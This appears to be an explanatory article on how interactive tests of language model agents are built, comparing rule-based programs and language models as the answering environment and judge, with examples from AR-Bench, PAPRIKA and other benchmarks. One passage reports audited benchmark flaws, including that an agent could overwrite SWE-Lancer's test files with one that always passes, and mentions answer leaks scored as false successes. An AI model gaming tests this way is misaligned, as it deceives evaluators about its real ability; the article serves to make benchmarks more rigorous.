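# Programs and language models as the interactive environment in tests of language model agents

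## What answers the agent in an interactive test

A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of text. An agent is such a model working toward a goal over many steps. It asks a question or operates a piece of software, receives a result, and chooses its next step accordingly. Companies and researchers test agents to find out what they can do and how they behave. Many of these tests are interactive, which means the agent gets a reply to each action before it acts again. The replies can come from a short program that follows fixed rules, or from a second language model that plays a customer, a murder suspect or the host of a guessing game. The choice affects the score because the agent has to reason from the replies it gets, and a wrong or careless reply can make a good agent fail or a poor one succeed.

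### Fixed questions and interactive tests

The older kind of test uses a fixed set of questions written in advance, and a scorer compares the model's answers with a key. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, works like this. Each question contains everything the model needs to answer it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, call answering such questions passive reasoning, and give the example of combining 3, 8, 4 and 6 to make 24. In what they call active reasoning, the model starts with only part of the information and has to ask for the rest, as a doctor asks about symptoms or a travel agent asks about the budget.

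In one puzzle, a family receives a letter from a man who was officially declared dead and buried months ago. The model has to work out how this is possible, and it may ask yes-or-no questions. Suppose it asks whether the man was actually dead when the authorities declared him so, and the reply is no. It might then ask whether he faked his death to escape from something or someone, and the reply is yes. If the first reply had been yes, a sensible player would have asked who posted the letter instead. Because each question depends on earlier replies, the makers of the test cannot write out the conversation beforehand, and something has to produce the replies while the test runs.

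The language model that asks the questions is the agent, and the test measures its ability or behaviour. Each question is an action. The environment is everything that receives the agent's actions and returns something during the test. Each thing it returns is an observation, which in this puzzle is a yes or a no. The replies depend on a hidden state, the facts relevant to the task that the agent cannot see. Here the hidden state is a paragraph about a criminal who staged an accident, fled to a remote island and wrote home from there. An episode is one complete run of one task, from the first message until the run stops.

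Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the same loop in symbols in *Interactive Benchmarks*. At round $t$ the agent has the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an action. The agent chooses its next action $a_t$ based on this history, and the environment returns $o_{t+1}$. The episode ends when the agent submits a final answer or runs out of rounds. A fixed question is the shortest case, with one observation and one action.

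When Yue and colleagues gave six models 46 puzzles of the dead-man's-letter kind and asked for an answer from the opening text alone, all six scored 0%. With up to 20 rounds of questions and guesses, the best model, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4%. The gap is partly by design, since the puzzle experts who chose the 46 kept only those whose opening text leaves the solution open. But an interactive test can measure questioning only if the solution depends on the replies.

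### Replying and scoring

An interactive test needs something to reply to the agent during the episode and something to decide at the end whether the agent succeeded. The program or model that decides is called the judge.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the second job with an agent that books flights. The agent may say that the flight is booked, but the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, which a few lines of code can check. The guide adds that the "agent" being scored is a model together with its harness, the software that passes it messages and carries out its tool calls.

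A program, a language model or a person can do either job, replying to the agent or scoring it. The guide describes roughly these trade-offs for scoring. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can fail a correct answer in a form its author did not foresee. A model can handle free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to check them against human ones. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. The trade-offs are much the same for replying. Zhou and colleagues say they used models to reply because people would cost too much over so many rounds of conversation.

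Sometimes the same language model both answers the agent and judges whether it has succeeded, under separate instructions. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called PAPRIKA and ten groups of interactive tasks. A program replies to the agent in six of the groups, and a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, replies in the other four. In the game of twenty questions, GPT-4o-mini answers yes or no and is told to write "Goal reached" once the agent names the secret. It sometimes wrote this when the agent had not named the secret, so the researchers added a second call to the same model, with instructions only to check the guess, and discarded the episodes that failed this check.

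Papers often use "judge" both for what answers the agent and for what scores it. In Yue and colleagues' test, the judge answers the agent's questions and also evaluates its solution. Zhou and colleagues call the model that answers yes-or-no questions a judge, even though a separate formula scores the final answer. Reserving the word for the scorer is safer, because a test can have a sound scorer and bad replies, or the reverse.

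### AR-Bench and its three tasks

AR-Bench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, uses both programs and language models as environments under one set of rules. It has 6,040 puzzles of three types, of which 100 of each type are reserved for testing. The agent normally gets 25 rounds.

In the number-guessing game, the agent must find a four-digit number with no repeated digits, out of 5,040 possibilities (10 × 9 × 8 × 7). After each guess, the agent learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. If the secret is 4071 and the agent guesses 4170, the reply is two digits in the right place and two in the wrong place. This reply comes from an oracle function, a program that uses fixed rules to compute what the environment returns from the hidden truth and the agent's action.

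The situation puzzles are strange stories, such as the one about the dead man's letter. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them, starting from a single paradoxical sentence and adding explanations branch by branch, and people then checked that each solution was coherent. For these puzzles, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, replies to the agent. It receives the opening, the full explanation and the agent's latest question, and must answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". A language model that has the hidden truth and answers questions about it is called a model answerer.

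In the detective cases, the agent questions five suspects, one at a time, and then names the murderer. The murderer has a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon, while an innocent suspect lacks at least one of these. Llama-3.1-405B plays all the suspects, but for each one it gets only that suspect's name, role and first-person account of the day, and it must answer in one sentence. One suspect in each case has no connection to the crime. In the published sample, the model playing this suspect gets no account and is instead told to pick up details from the detective and use them to cause confusion.

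| Task | Hidden state | What replies | Form of the reply | Score for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing numbers | A four-digit number | Oracle function | Two counts | Exact match |
| Situation puzzles | The story behind an odd event | Llama-3.1-405B | Yes, no or unknown | Overlap of characters with the true story |
| Detective cases | Each suspect's day, and who did it | Llama-3.1-405B | One sentence | Right or wrong name |

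Whether a program or a language model answers the agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A guess can only be one of 5,040 numbers, so a program can answer all of them with one rule. But the agent can ask a suspect anything in English, and no known rule covers every question. Zhou and colleagues explain the choice the same way, saying that rule-based functions work when the set of possible actions is small and that open-ended questions call for a model.

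Llama-3.1-405B was chosen to play the suspects so that the test could be reproduced. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so another laboratory with enough hardware can run the same suspects years later. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it.

AR-Bench also measures progress during an episode. Each puzzle and case comes with a list of key questions, and Llama-3.1-405B, the same model that gives the agent its replies, judges how many of those questions the conversation has answered so far.

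### What the environment needs to know

The model in the environment does not need to be better than the agent at the agent's task, although it is often described as the stronger model. The oracle function in the number game, for example, cannot play the game. It gives perfect replies because it has the secret number and only has to compare digits.

The environment's advantage over the agent is usually information. In one of the customer-service tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, a refrigerator beeps and does not cool, and the agent has to find out why. GPT-4o-mini plays the customer and is instructed to answer like someone with little technical knowledge. Its instructions also contain the solution, that the door is slightly open, which it must not give away. The simulated customer therefore does not need the skill being tested in the agent, which is working back from a symptom to a cause.

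Other test builders have also used an answering model that was not superior to all the agents being tested. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) tested agents of up to about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of that size, to answer all of them. Yue and colleagues used Grok-4.1-fast to answer the questions in their puzzles, and it was also one of the six models tested.

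The model that plays better is not always the one that answers more accurately. In the 2025 results for AR-Bench, GPT-4o did better than Llama-3.1-405B as a player in all three tasks (54 against 43 in the detective cases, 63 against 55 in the puzzles and 35 against 12 in the number game), but Llama-3.1-405B was more accurate at answering the puzzle questions. The two roles require different skills, since a player must think of questions that narrow down the possibilities and an answerer must read a paragraph closely without going beyond it.

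A model that answers the agent needs some ability even when it has the hidden information. Tajwar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could not give accurate feedback in Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word and learns which letters are right. The model would have had the secret word but still made mistakes, so they wrote a program to give the feedback instead. The simulated customer also has to work out whether a repair the agent suggests would fix the fault. In addition, a model has to use the information it has. In the library case, the account for the librarian, Clara Whitmore, has her overhear a heated argument and then see one of the suspects leave visibly upset. When the agent asked whether she had noticed anything unusual that evening, the model playing her replied that everything had seemed normal. AR-Bench gives suspects roles that may help or hinder the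 detective, so the model could have been playing its role or could equally have made a mistake, and the agent cannot tell which.

### Repeatability and validity

The value of a test result depends on whether the test is repeatable and valid. A test is repeatable if running it again gives the same result, and valid if its score supports the claim people base on it.

To check repeatability, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with the same environment and compare the scores. The scores rarely match exactly, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and an interactive test may have two of them talking to each other. Tajwar and colleagues ran each test task four times and averaged the results to allow for variation in both the agent and the environment.

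*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps behind a benchmark. Its designers start with a phenomenon, such as mathematical reasoning in several steps. They choose a task to represent it, such as school word problems, and a metric to score the task, such as an exact match with the right number. They then use the score to make a claim about the phenomenon. The paper defines construct validity as the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim, and a problem at any step can weaken it. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

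A test can be repeatable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, notes that a benchmark can return the same score repeatedly while missing much of what it should measure.

AR-Bench scores situation puzzles by comparing the text characters in the agent's explanation with those in the true one. Let $P$ be the share of the agent's characters that can be paired with matching characters in the true text, and $R$ the share of the true text's characters that can be paired with matching characters in the agent's. The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when both shares are 1. The metric ignores order, so, as Echarghaoui and colleagues point out, a random shuffle of the right characters can get full marks. A wrong answer can too. If the true explanation is "the man bit the dog", a program computing this metric will give "the dog bit the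 man" a score of 1 every time. Echarghaoui and colleagues dropped the metric and checked whether the two explanations meant the same thing.

A program's replies can be consistently wrong. Suppose a programmer swaps the two counts in the number game, so that the function reports misplaced digits as correctly placed ones and vice versa. Every rerun would give the same replies, and an agent that reasoned flawlessly from them would rule out the true number on most guesses. Its low score would be repeatable, but the bug would be the cause.

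Even when the replies are correct and the metric is sound, a test's validity depends on what its scores are taken to show. A high score in the number game is good evidence that an agent can draw conclusions from exact feedback. Zhou and colleagues motivate their benchmark with doctors and travel agents, whose clients are vague, forget things and misunderstand questions. They defend the puzzles as a controlled first step that isolates the skill of asking for missing information, and grant that real conversations can be messier. A high score in the number game is weak evidence that an agent can question patients as a doctor must, even if repeated tests give the same score.

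## Oracle functions: environments that follow fixed rules

An oracle function takes two inputs, the hidden state $s$ and the agent's action $a$. It returns an observation $o$ for the agent, together with the state as it stands after the action, $s'$:

$$(s', o) = f(s, a)$$

In AR-Bench's number-guessing game, the state never changes because the secret number stays the same whatever the agent guesses. In Battleship, where the agent fires at hidden ships, the state changes because the program has to record which cells have been hit. In both games, a programmer fixed the rule $f$ before the test began.

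### The number game, worked through

The rule for the number game fits in a few lines:

```
reply(secret, guess):
    if guess is not four different digits:
        return "invalid guess"
    in_place  = how many positions hold the same digit in both numbers
    shared    = how many digits of the guess occur anywhere in the secret
    misplaced = shared - in_place
    return in_place, misplaced
```

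Suppose the secret is 5372 and the agent guesses 3578. The 7 is third in both numbers, so one digit is in place. The 3 and the 5 are also in the secret, but in other positions, and the 8 is not in it. The function returns 1 and 2.

We can count the secrets that fit this reply. Any of the four guessed digits could be the one in the right position. Any of the other three could be the one missing from the secret, and the remaining two can then sit in wrong positions in three ways. The position left over must hold one of the six digits not in the guess. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 216 secrets, out of 5,040 possible at the start. Information theory measures such a reduction in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. This reply provides $\log_2(5040/216) \approx 4.5$ of the roughly 12.3 bits needed to find the secret.

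A sensible second guess is one of the 216, such as 5374. The function returns three digits in place and none misplaced, and only seven secrets fit both replies: 5370, 5371, 5372, 5376, 5379, 5874 and 8374. Anyone who runs the game with the same secret and guesses will get the same replies.

Because the replies are exact, researchers can trace a wrong conclusion to the agent without first checking whether the feedback was right. Zhou and colleagues examined the number games that GPT-4o lost in their 2025 tests. In 61% of them the model misunderstood the feedback, and in 55% it identified a correct digit but not its position.

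A formula can also measure progress during the game, without a language model as judge. Zhou and colleagues give each guess one point for every digit in the right place and half a point for every correct but misplaced digit, then divide the total by four. The table compares this score with what an agent learns from some possible replies to its first guess.

| In place | Misplaced | Secrets left | Information (bits) | Progress score |
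|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,440 | 1.8 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 360 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 216 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 72 | 6.1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

The score measures how close the guess was to the secret, not how much the agent found out. A first guess with no correct digits scores zero, even though it rules out 93% of the possibilities. A correctly calculated score can therefore mislead someone who reads it as a measure of good questioning.

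### Six games in PAPRIKA

The table sets out the six PAPRIKA task groups in which Tajwar and colleagues had a program reply to the agent.

| Task group | Hidden state | Action | Observation | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | A five-letter word | A word | A statement about each letter | 6 |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code, repeats allowed | A code | Two counts | 12 |
| Battleship | Positions of three ships | A cell of the grid | Hit or miss, with the type of ship | 20 |
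| Minesweeper | Positions of the mines | A cell of the grid | Number of mines next to it, or the end of the game | 20 |
| Cellular automata | One of 256 rules | A complete rule | What the guessed rule produces, beside the true output | 6 |
| Bandit | How often each button pays | A button | 1 or 0 | 20, then a final choice |

Mastermind is nearly the same as the AR-Bench game, but repeated digits make it harder to program. The short function above rejects guesses such as 1111. Without that check, it would score 1111 against the secret 1706 as one digit in place and three misplaced, although the secret has only one 1. The Mastermind rules avoid this by ignoring extra copies of a digit.

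A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. The next value of a cell depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The agent sees up to three rows before and after one step and has to infer the rule. Sometimes the rows do not contain all eight patterns, so several rules fit equally well. The program accepts any rule that reproduces the outputs, because the agent cannot tell which of the matching rules was used.

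### Programs that use chance

The bandit task is named after slot machines. The agent has five coloured buttons, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. It gets 20 presses and must then name the button most likely to give a 1. To set the probabilities, the program first draws a number $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.2. It then sets the best button's probability to $0.5 + \epsilon$ and draws the others from the range 0 to $0.5 - \epsilon$.

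The same press can therefore return 1 in one run and 0 in the next, even though a program is replying. In the closest pair this set-up allows, the best button returns 1 60% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time. If the agent presses each button four times, the worse button will have returned more 1s in about 17% of runs, and the two will tie in another 23%. An agent that reasons perfectly from what it has seen will therefore sometimes name the wrong button. Tajwar and colleagues deal with this by averaging over 100 random settings of the buttons, with four episodes for each.

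For a program that involves chance, the definition needs a third input, a random number $u$, so that $(s', o) = f(s, a, u)$. Computers usually take these numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. If researchers record the seed and the version of the program, they can replay an episode with the same random numbers. Without the seed, they can only repeat the test many times and compare averages.

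In Minesweeper, the same seed may not produce the same board. The program places the mines only after the agent opens its first cell, so that the first move is always safe, and two agents that open different cells can therefore face different boards. Tajwar and colleagues point out that this makes their good and bad Minesweeper episodes improper pairs for the training method they used, though they saw no significant effect in practice. An evaluator who wants every agent to play the same board can fix the opening move as well as the seed.

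### Programs whose rule is the secret

In the ORACLE benchmark, as in the cellular automaton game, the agent has to find the rule itself, whereas in the number game it knows the rule and looks for a number. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines each ORACLE environment as a hidden function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from valid inputs to outputs. The benchmark has 96 environments, 51 easy and 45 hard, in six groups: algorithms, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games.

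With a cipher, the agent submits any text and receives the encrypted version. With a mechanical system, it submits a time and receives the coordinates of every object. After a set number of trials, 10 or 20 in the main experiments, it has to predict the outputs for inputs it has not tried, and the program marks each prediction right or wrong. In the puzzles the agent has to find a hidden answer instead, and in the games it has to score well against an opponent. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 19 models from 2024 and 2025 that were tested, got more than 70% on most of the easy environments and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to poor planning, meaning that the models did not choose trials to test and refine a hypothesis.

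Language models wrote the ORACLE programs. One model turned a plain English description into code, another played a trial game against the code, and a third read the log and repaired the code until it found no more faults. The third model also looked for code that ran without errors but did not follow the description. Yin and colleagues argue that using models as programmers does not bias the test as long as the code follows the description, because the agent never sees the code.

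A wrong rule does more harm when the agent expects the correct one. If a cipher program shifts letters by four places instead of the three in its description, the agent can still discover the shift of four, and the score remains fair because the program marks predictions against that same shift. But if a mechanical system gets gravity wrong, an agent that knows physics may predict from real gravity and lose marks. A wrong rule would do even more harm in the number game, because the agent is given the rule in writing and relies on it in every deduction.

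### Actions the program cannot handle

A program can only reply to an action it can read. In the rule-based PAPRIKA games, the agent may think in free text but must put its move between two markers. If the agent breaks the format at any turn, Tajwar and colleagues end the episode and count the whole task as failed.

This mixes two abilities in one score. Suppose an agent makes a formatting slip on 2% of its turns. These slips alone would lose it about 11% of six-turn Wordle games and about a third of 20-turn Battleship games ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). Its Battleship score would look much worse than its Wordle score even if it played both games equally well. Part of the difference between two agents' scores could likewise come from how often each makes formatting slips.

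The researchers also tried two small models trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning was so long that they had not reached a final answer after 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A program that reads a move from between two markers cannot reply to such output, however good the reasoning is.

Test builders can choose a milder rule. When an agent in Battleship fires at a cell it has already hit, the program points this out and the agent loses only the turn. A program could treat a missing marker the same way and ask for the move again. It could also count format failures separately, so that readers can see how many games the agent lost through poor play.

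Better parsing does not help when the agent does something sensible that the programmer did not foresee. In the number game, an agent could reasonably ask whether the first digit is odd, since the answer would rule out exactly half of the secrets, but the program accepts only guesses. A programmer could add this question and others like it, but each needs its own rule. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their function restricts the player in this way.

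Tajwar and colleagues ran into the same problem when they wanted a murder mystery. Existing text adventures match whatever the player types against a list of valid actions. These games were hard for language models to play, because a reasonable action fails if it is worded differently from the list. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the environment instead.

Ordinary conversation is even harder for a program to handle. In one published message from the refrigerator task, the agent asks whether the customer has checked the temperature settings, whether the temperature is correct and whether the doors are closed properly. Only the last question bears on the fault, which is a door standing slightly open. A program would have to separate the questions, connect "closed properly" with the open door, and reply as a customer would. It could handle this message if someone had prepared for it, but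 the next agent will word its questions differently. In such tasks, a program can still limit a model that writes the customer's replies, for instance by rejecting any outside a permitted list.

### Rules that are wrong every time

Where a program can be used, it applies its author's mistakes as consistently as its correct rules. In a minor example from PAPRIKA's Wordle, the secret word is "toast" and the agent guesses "boost". The program marks the first o as correct and in place, and reports that the second o is in the word but in a different position. This is literally true, but the only o in "toast" is the one the program has just confirmed. A player could easily conclude that the word has two o's, which would rule out the right answer. In a published episode, the agent writes that it will look for a place for the remaining o, and it needs three more guesses to reach "toast". The Mastermind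 rules guard against this kind of double counting.

Much larger mistakes have gone unnoticed in well-known tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks or their set-up in seven, flaws in the scoring in seven, and gaps in the reporting in all ten. The paper's item-by-item tables match these totals.

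In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's written policy. A language model plays the customer, but fixed code decides whether the agent succeeded. The code compares the final database with the correct one, and in some tasks it also checks the agent's messages for a required piece of text. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the policy says can't be changed. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

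An agent that does nothing also leaves the database in that state. Zhu and colleagues report that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which prints the entire database, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because its output contains the required text whenever that text comes directly from the database.

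The audit describes this as overestimating performance by 38%, which is true of the agent that does nothing, since its real ability is zero. Other agents' scores on the airline tasks are not necessarily 38 points too high, because a competent agent passes the impossible tasks by checking the policy and refusing. But you can't tell from the score whether an agent did that or simply did nothing. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% in total, less than the 38% available for doing nothing, so it must have failed some of the impossible tasks, presumably by making changes it should have refused to make.

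Repeating the test does not expose the fault. Pass^k measures reliability as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of the same task. For most agents it falls as $k$ grows, because they sometimes fail a task that they passed before. An agent that does nothing behaves identically every time, so its score stays at 38% for any $k$ and improves relative to theirs as $k$ grows.

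The other cases in the audit show how differently fixed rules can go wrong:

- SWE-Lancer, which sets freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in an archive with a password. The password did not stop anyone from listing the files or overwriting them, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing a single job.
- KernelBench asks for fast code for graphics chips and checks it on random inputs. For some tasks these inputs hardly test anything. If a function subtracts 2 from its input and turns negative results into zero, then every input between 0 and 1 gives zero, and code that always returns zero passes. The checks also never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the share of correct programs was overstated by 31 percentage points.
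- OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and some of its checks look for particular elements on live websites. The websites changed and the checks did not, which broke 13 of the 46 problems in the section on the Chrome browser. The leading open-source agent scored 28 points lower there than it should have.

OSWorld also shows that an environment with fixed code can still change if the code depends on something outside it. Its rules were correct when they were written but later became wrong, although nobody had edited them.

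All these figures describe the versions that the auditors examined in 2025, and the developers may have fixed the faults since. A fault in a program is easy to demonstrate because anyone can reproduce it. If the scoring was wrong, researchers can correct the rule and rescore their saved episodes, but if the replies were wrong, they have to run the episodes again, since the agent would have acted differently on correct replies. For example, with its two counts swapped, the number game's first reply, to 3578, would have been two in place and one misplaced, which leaves 72 possible secrets that do not include 5372.

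## A language model that answers questions about a hidden truth

Suppose the secret is a pair of gloves and the agent may ask any yes-or-no question. It could ask whether people wear it in winter, whether a surgeon would use it, or whether shops sell it individually. A program could only look up the answers in a table of facts about gloves, and the next secret would need another table.

In *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered using a lookup table to answer the agent's questions but decided against it. In their benchmark, the agent asks about the material, shape, size and surface of a hidden object, then picks from eight candidates something the object can do, such as pierce things or store liquid. Even on this narrow topic, the questions varied widely. The most common one, whether the object is made of a rigid material, accounted for only 7.5% of the 373,060 questions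 in the test games. "Is the object hollow?" and "Is the object hollow inside?" were both among the twenty most common, and a table would need an entry for each.

Other games need more than yes-or-no answers. In PAPRIKA's city game, the agent can ask what the city is best known for, and in its murder mystery, the agent can question a witness or inspect an exhibit. A language model can respond to all of these because it has general knowledge of cities and everyday objects and can write in character.

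### Building the answerer

In 2023 researchers still trained a model specially to answer the questions. For *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write both sides of about 1,000 conversations for twenty questions and a city-guessing game. They then trained one copy of the small model GPT-2 medium to ask the questions and another to answer them, and had the two play 100,000 games of each kind. They accepted that such replies might "deviate drastically from human behavior" because they were comparing training methods, not testing how well models talk to people.

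Tajwar and colleagues took over both games for PAPRIKA and replaced the special training with written instructions to GPT-4o-mini. Their version of twenty questions works like this when the secret is "Gloves":

1. The instructions contain the secret and the rules. GPT-4o-mini must answer truthfully with "Yes" or "No" and add nothing else. There is also a rule for near misses. If the secret is software engineering, "Is the occupation Engineer?" gets a no, but "Is the occupation a type of engineering?" gets a yes.
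2. The agent asks a question and GPT-4o-mini replies. The researchers set its temperature to zero, so that it picks the most probable next word instead of drawing one partly at random.
3. A string filter, which is a few lines of ordinary code, compares the reply with the three permitted ones: "Yes", "No" and "Goal reached". If the reply is anything else, GPT-4o-mini gets another try. After five bad replies the researchers discard the episode.
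4. "Goal reached" is the stop signal. Because GPT-4o-mini sometimes writes it too early, the judge, a second call to the same model, compares the agent's latest message with the secret, guided by a few examples.

The five tries probably help less than they seem to, because at temperature zero the model will usually give the same bad reply to the same input. It would make sense to add a reminder of the rules before trying again. Discarding episodes also makes the remaining ones a less fair sample of how the agent plays, because the discarded episodes will tend to be those in which the agent asked something that is hard to answer in one word.

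It can also be unclear whether the judge should count a guess as correct. The judge's examples show that asking "Does the invention have wheels?" does not count as guessing a car. But in the published sample, the agent guesses "a glove", while the judge's instructions require that the player has "precisely guessed Gloves". A model that follows this wording strictly might reject the singular, which people would accept.

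In the murder mystery, GPT-4o-mini writes "Goal reached" after any final accusation, right or wrong. The judge alone decides whether the detective has named the culprit. This arrangement is cleaner because the model that answers the questions doesn't also have to score the game.

In some tests, a language model also screens the questions before they are answered. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) uses three separate instances of Llama-3.3-70B to ask, screen and answer. The instance that asks never sees the secret in its instructions, and the one that screens rejects questions such as "What is the object?". Jiang and colleagues use Qwen3-14B both to screen and to answer. In their game, the agent may not ask what the object is for, and it loses after three rejected questions in a row.

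This screening had a large effect on some scores. It ended 36.4% of GPT-5-mini's games, and the model's success rate was 22.8%. When Jiang and colleagues left those games out, the rate rose to 35.8%, which moves GPT-5-mini from twelfth to seventh among the 15 models. The games left out may have been harder than average, so 35.8% could be too high. But much of the model's trouble was with the rules for asking, and a reader who saw only the 22.8% figure would probably conclude that it reasons badly about objects.

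Another way to restrict the answering model is to stop it from writing the answers. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a clinical task based on diagnostic decision trees from guidelines and textbooks. The agent asks about a patient in its own words, and the answering model only decides which item on the decision tree, if any, the question matches. The agent then receives the recorded value of that item, or "Not sure" if nothing matches. The answering model can still match the wrong item, but it can't make up a symptom.

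### Leaks and false successes

In one published episode of the city game, GPT-4o-mini, which was answering the questions, revealed the secret city even though its instructions said that it must not reveal the name "UNDER ANY CIRCUMSTANCES". The agent, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had guessed Santiago de Cuba and said that this was its twelfth and final question, although the game allows twenty. GPT-4o-mini replied that the guess was wrong, thanked the agent for playing and told it that the city was Camaguey, in Cuba.

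This is a leak, a reply that gives the agent hidden information it was supposed to work out or ask for. In its next message, the agent praised Camaguey as a beautiful city and said it should have guessed it earlier. The judge accepted this, which made the episode a false success, an episode scored as solved although the agent did not solve it. The judge's published instructions include only the agent's last message, which contained the right name, so the judge could not tell that GPT-4o-mini had given the agent the name one turn before. A judge that read the whole conversation might have noticed the leak.

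Tajwar and colleagues call such cases "environment hacking", though the agent in this transcript does not appear to have attacked the answerer. The agent announced that the game was over, and GPT-4o-mini then revealed the answer. Evaluators should therefore expect leaks even when an agent is not trying to cheat.

In twenty questions, the string filter prevents this kind of leak because "Yes" and "No" can't contain a name. Tajwar and colleagues note that they could not use such a filter in the city game, where any sentence may be a proper reply. A weaker filter would still have worked here. The code has access to the secret, so it can reject any reply that mentions Camaguey before the agent does. This filter would miss a reply that revealed the city indirectly, such as "It is the capital of Ukraine" when the answer is Kyiv.

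GPT-4o-mini also made the opposite mistake. It frequently treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities, so it could reject a correct answer. The judge's instructions use this pair as an example of two names for one city, but the judge only removes successes that GPT-4o-mini announced by mistake. The researchers describe no check that restores successes GPT-4o-mini missed.

A language model that answers questions may also have to invent details. The murder mystery's hidden truth is a single paragraph in which a janitor called Akiko kills a museum curator, and the evidence is her fingerprints, some forged documents and surveillance footage. In the published sample, the agent accuses Akiko partly because of her story about voices in a back room and her knowledge of a hidden compartment in a scroll. Neither is in the paragraph, so either GPT-4o-mini or the agent made them up. Witnesses can't say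 anything beyond the paragraph without some invention, but invented clues may point to the wrong person, and two agents on the same case may receive different ones.

Tajwar and colleagues checked how often the scoring went wrong by reading 200 randomly chosen successful episodes from the four games in which a model answers. Three of them (1.5%) were false successes. This low rate is reassuring, but it is based on only three cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The rate may also differ between games. If 50 of the episodes came from the city game and all three false successes were among them, the rate for that game would be 6%.

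The check covered only successful episodes, so it couldn't catch wrong answers that made an agent fail. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had wrongly told an agent that people don't wear the secret item in winter, and the agent had spent its remaining questions on sandals and swimwear. The episode would have counted as a failure and been left out of the sample. So would an episode in which the agent named Kiev and was told no. False successes raise an agent's score and wrong answers mostly lower it, so we can't tell from the 1.5% whether the scores were too high or too low overall without reading failed episodes too.

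### Checking the answers against people

A more direct check is to collect questions that agents have asked, have people answer them, and count how often the model gives the same answer. The table shows the results for three yes-or-no games.

| Benchmark | Answerer | Questions checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-Bench, situation puzzles (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-405B | 200, plus an existing test | 96% |
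| AFFORDANCE 20Q (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 300 | 85.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 300 | 93.4% |
| | GPT-5 | 300 | 95.5% |
| Twenty questions (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B | 300 | 92.0% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 300 | 94.7% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 300 | 96.0% |

The 96% for AR-Bench means about one wrong reply per 25-round episode on average. The figure covers only the situation puzzles, where the reply is yes, no or unknown. Zhou and colleagues took the 200 questions from games that GPT-4o played, wrote the correct answers by hand, and combined them with questions from another benchmark, TurtleBenchmark. Llama-3.1-405B also plays the suspects in the detective cases, but a similar figure would be hard to produce there because a suspect may be evasive and a question can have many acceptable answers. For example, marking Clara Whitmore's claim that everything had seemed normal as right or wrong would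 require first deciding how honest she is supposed to be.

In AFFORDANCE 20Q, the answering model, Qwen3-14B, agreed with people on 98.0% of questions about material but only 84.8% of those about size. Jiang and colleagues give the model a description of each object's material and shape. The description doesn't include whether the object is larger than a shoebox, so the model has to estimate that. An agent that asks mostly about size therefore gets less accurate answers than one that asks mostly about material.

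Huang and colleagues validated their answerer the most thoroughly of the three, with four checks. The first was for consistency. In twenty questions, where the answerer may also say "pass" if neither yes nor no fits, they asked the model each question three times with some randomness. All three replies agreed for 92% to 96% of the questions, depending on the model and the set of secrets. In the clinical task, GPT-5-mini gave the same reply to identical input about 97.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 94%. Most of the changes were to or from "Not sure" rather than between definite answers.

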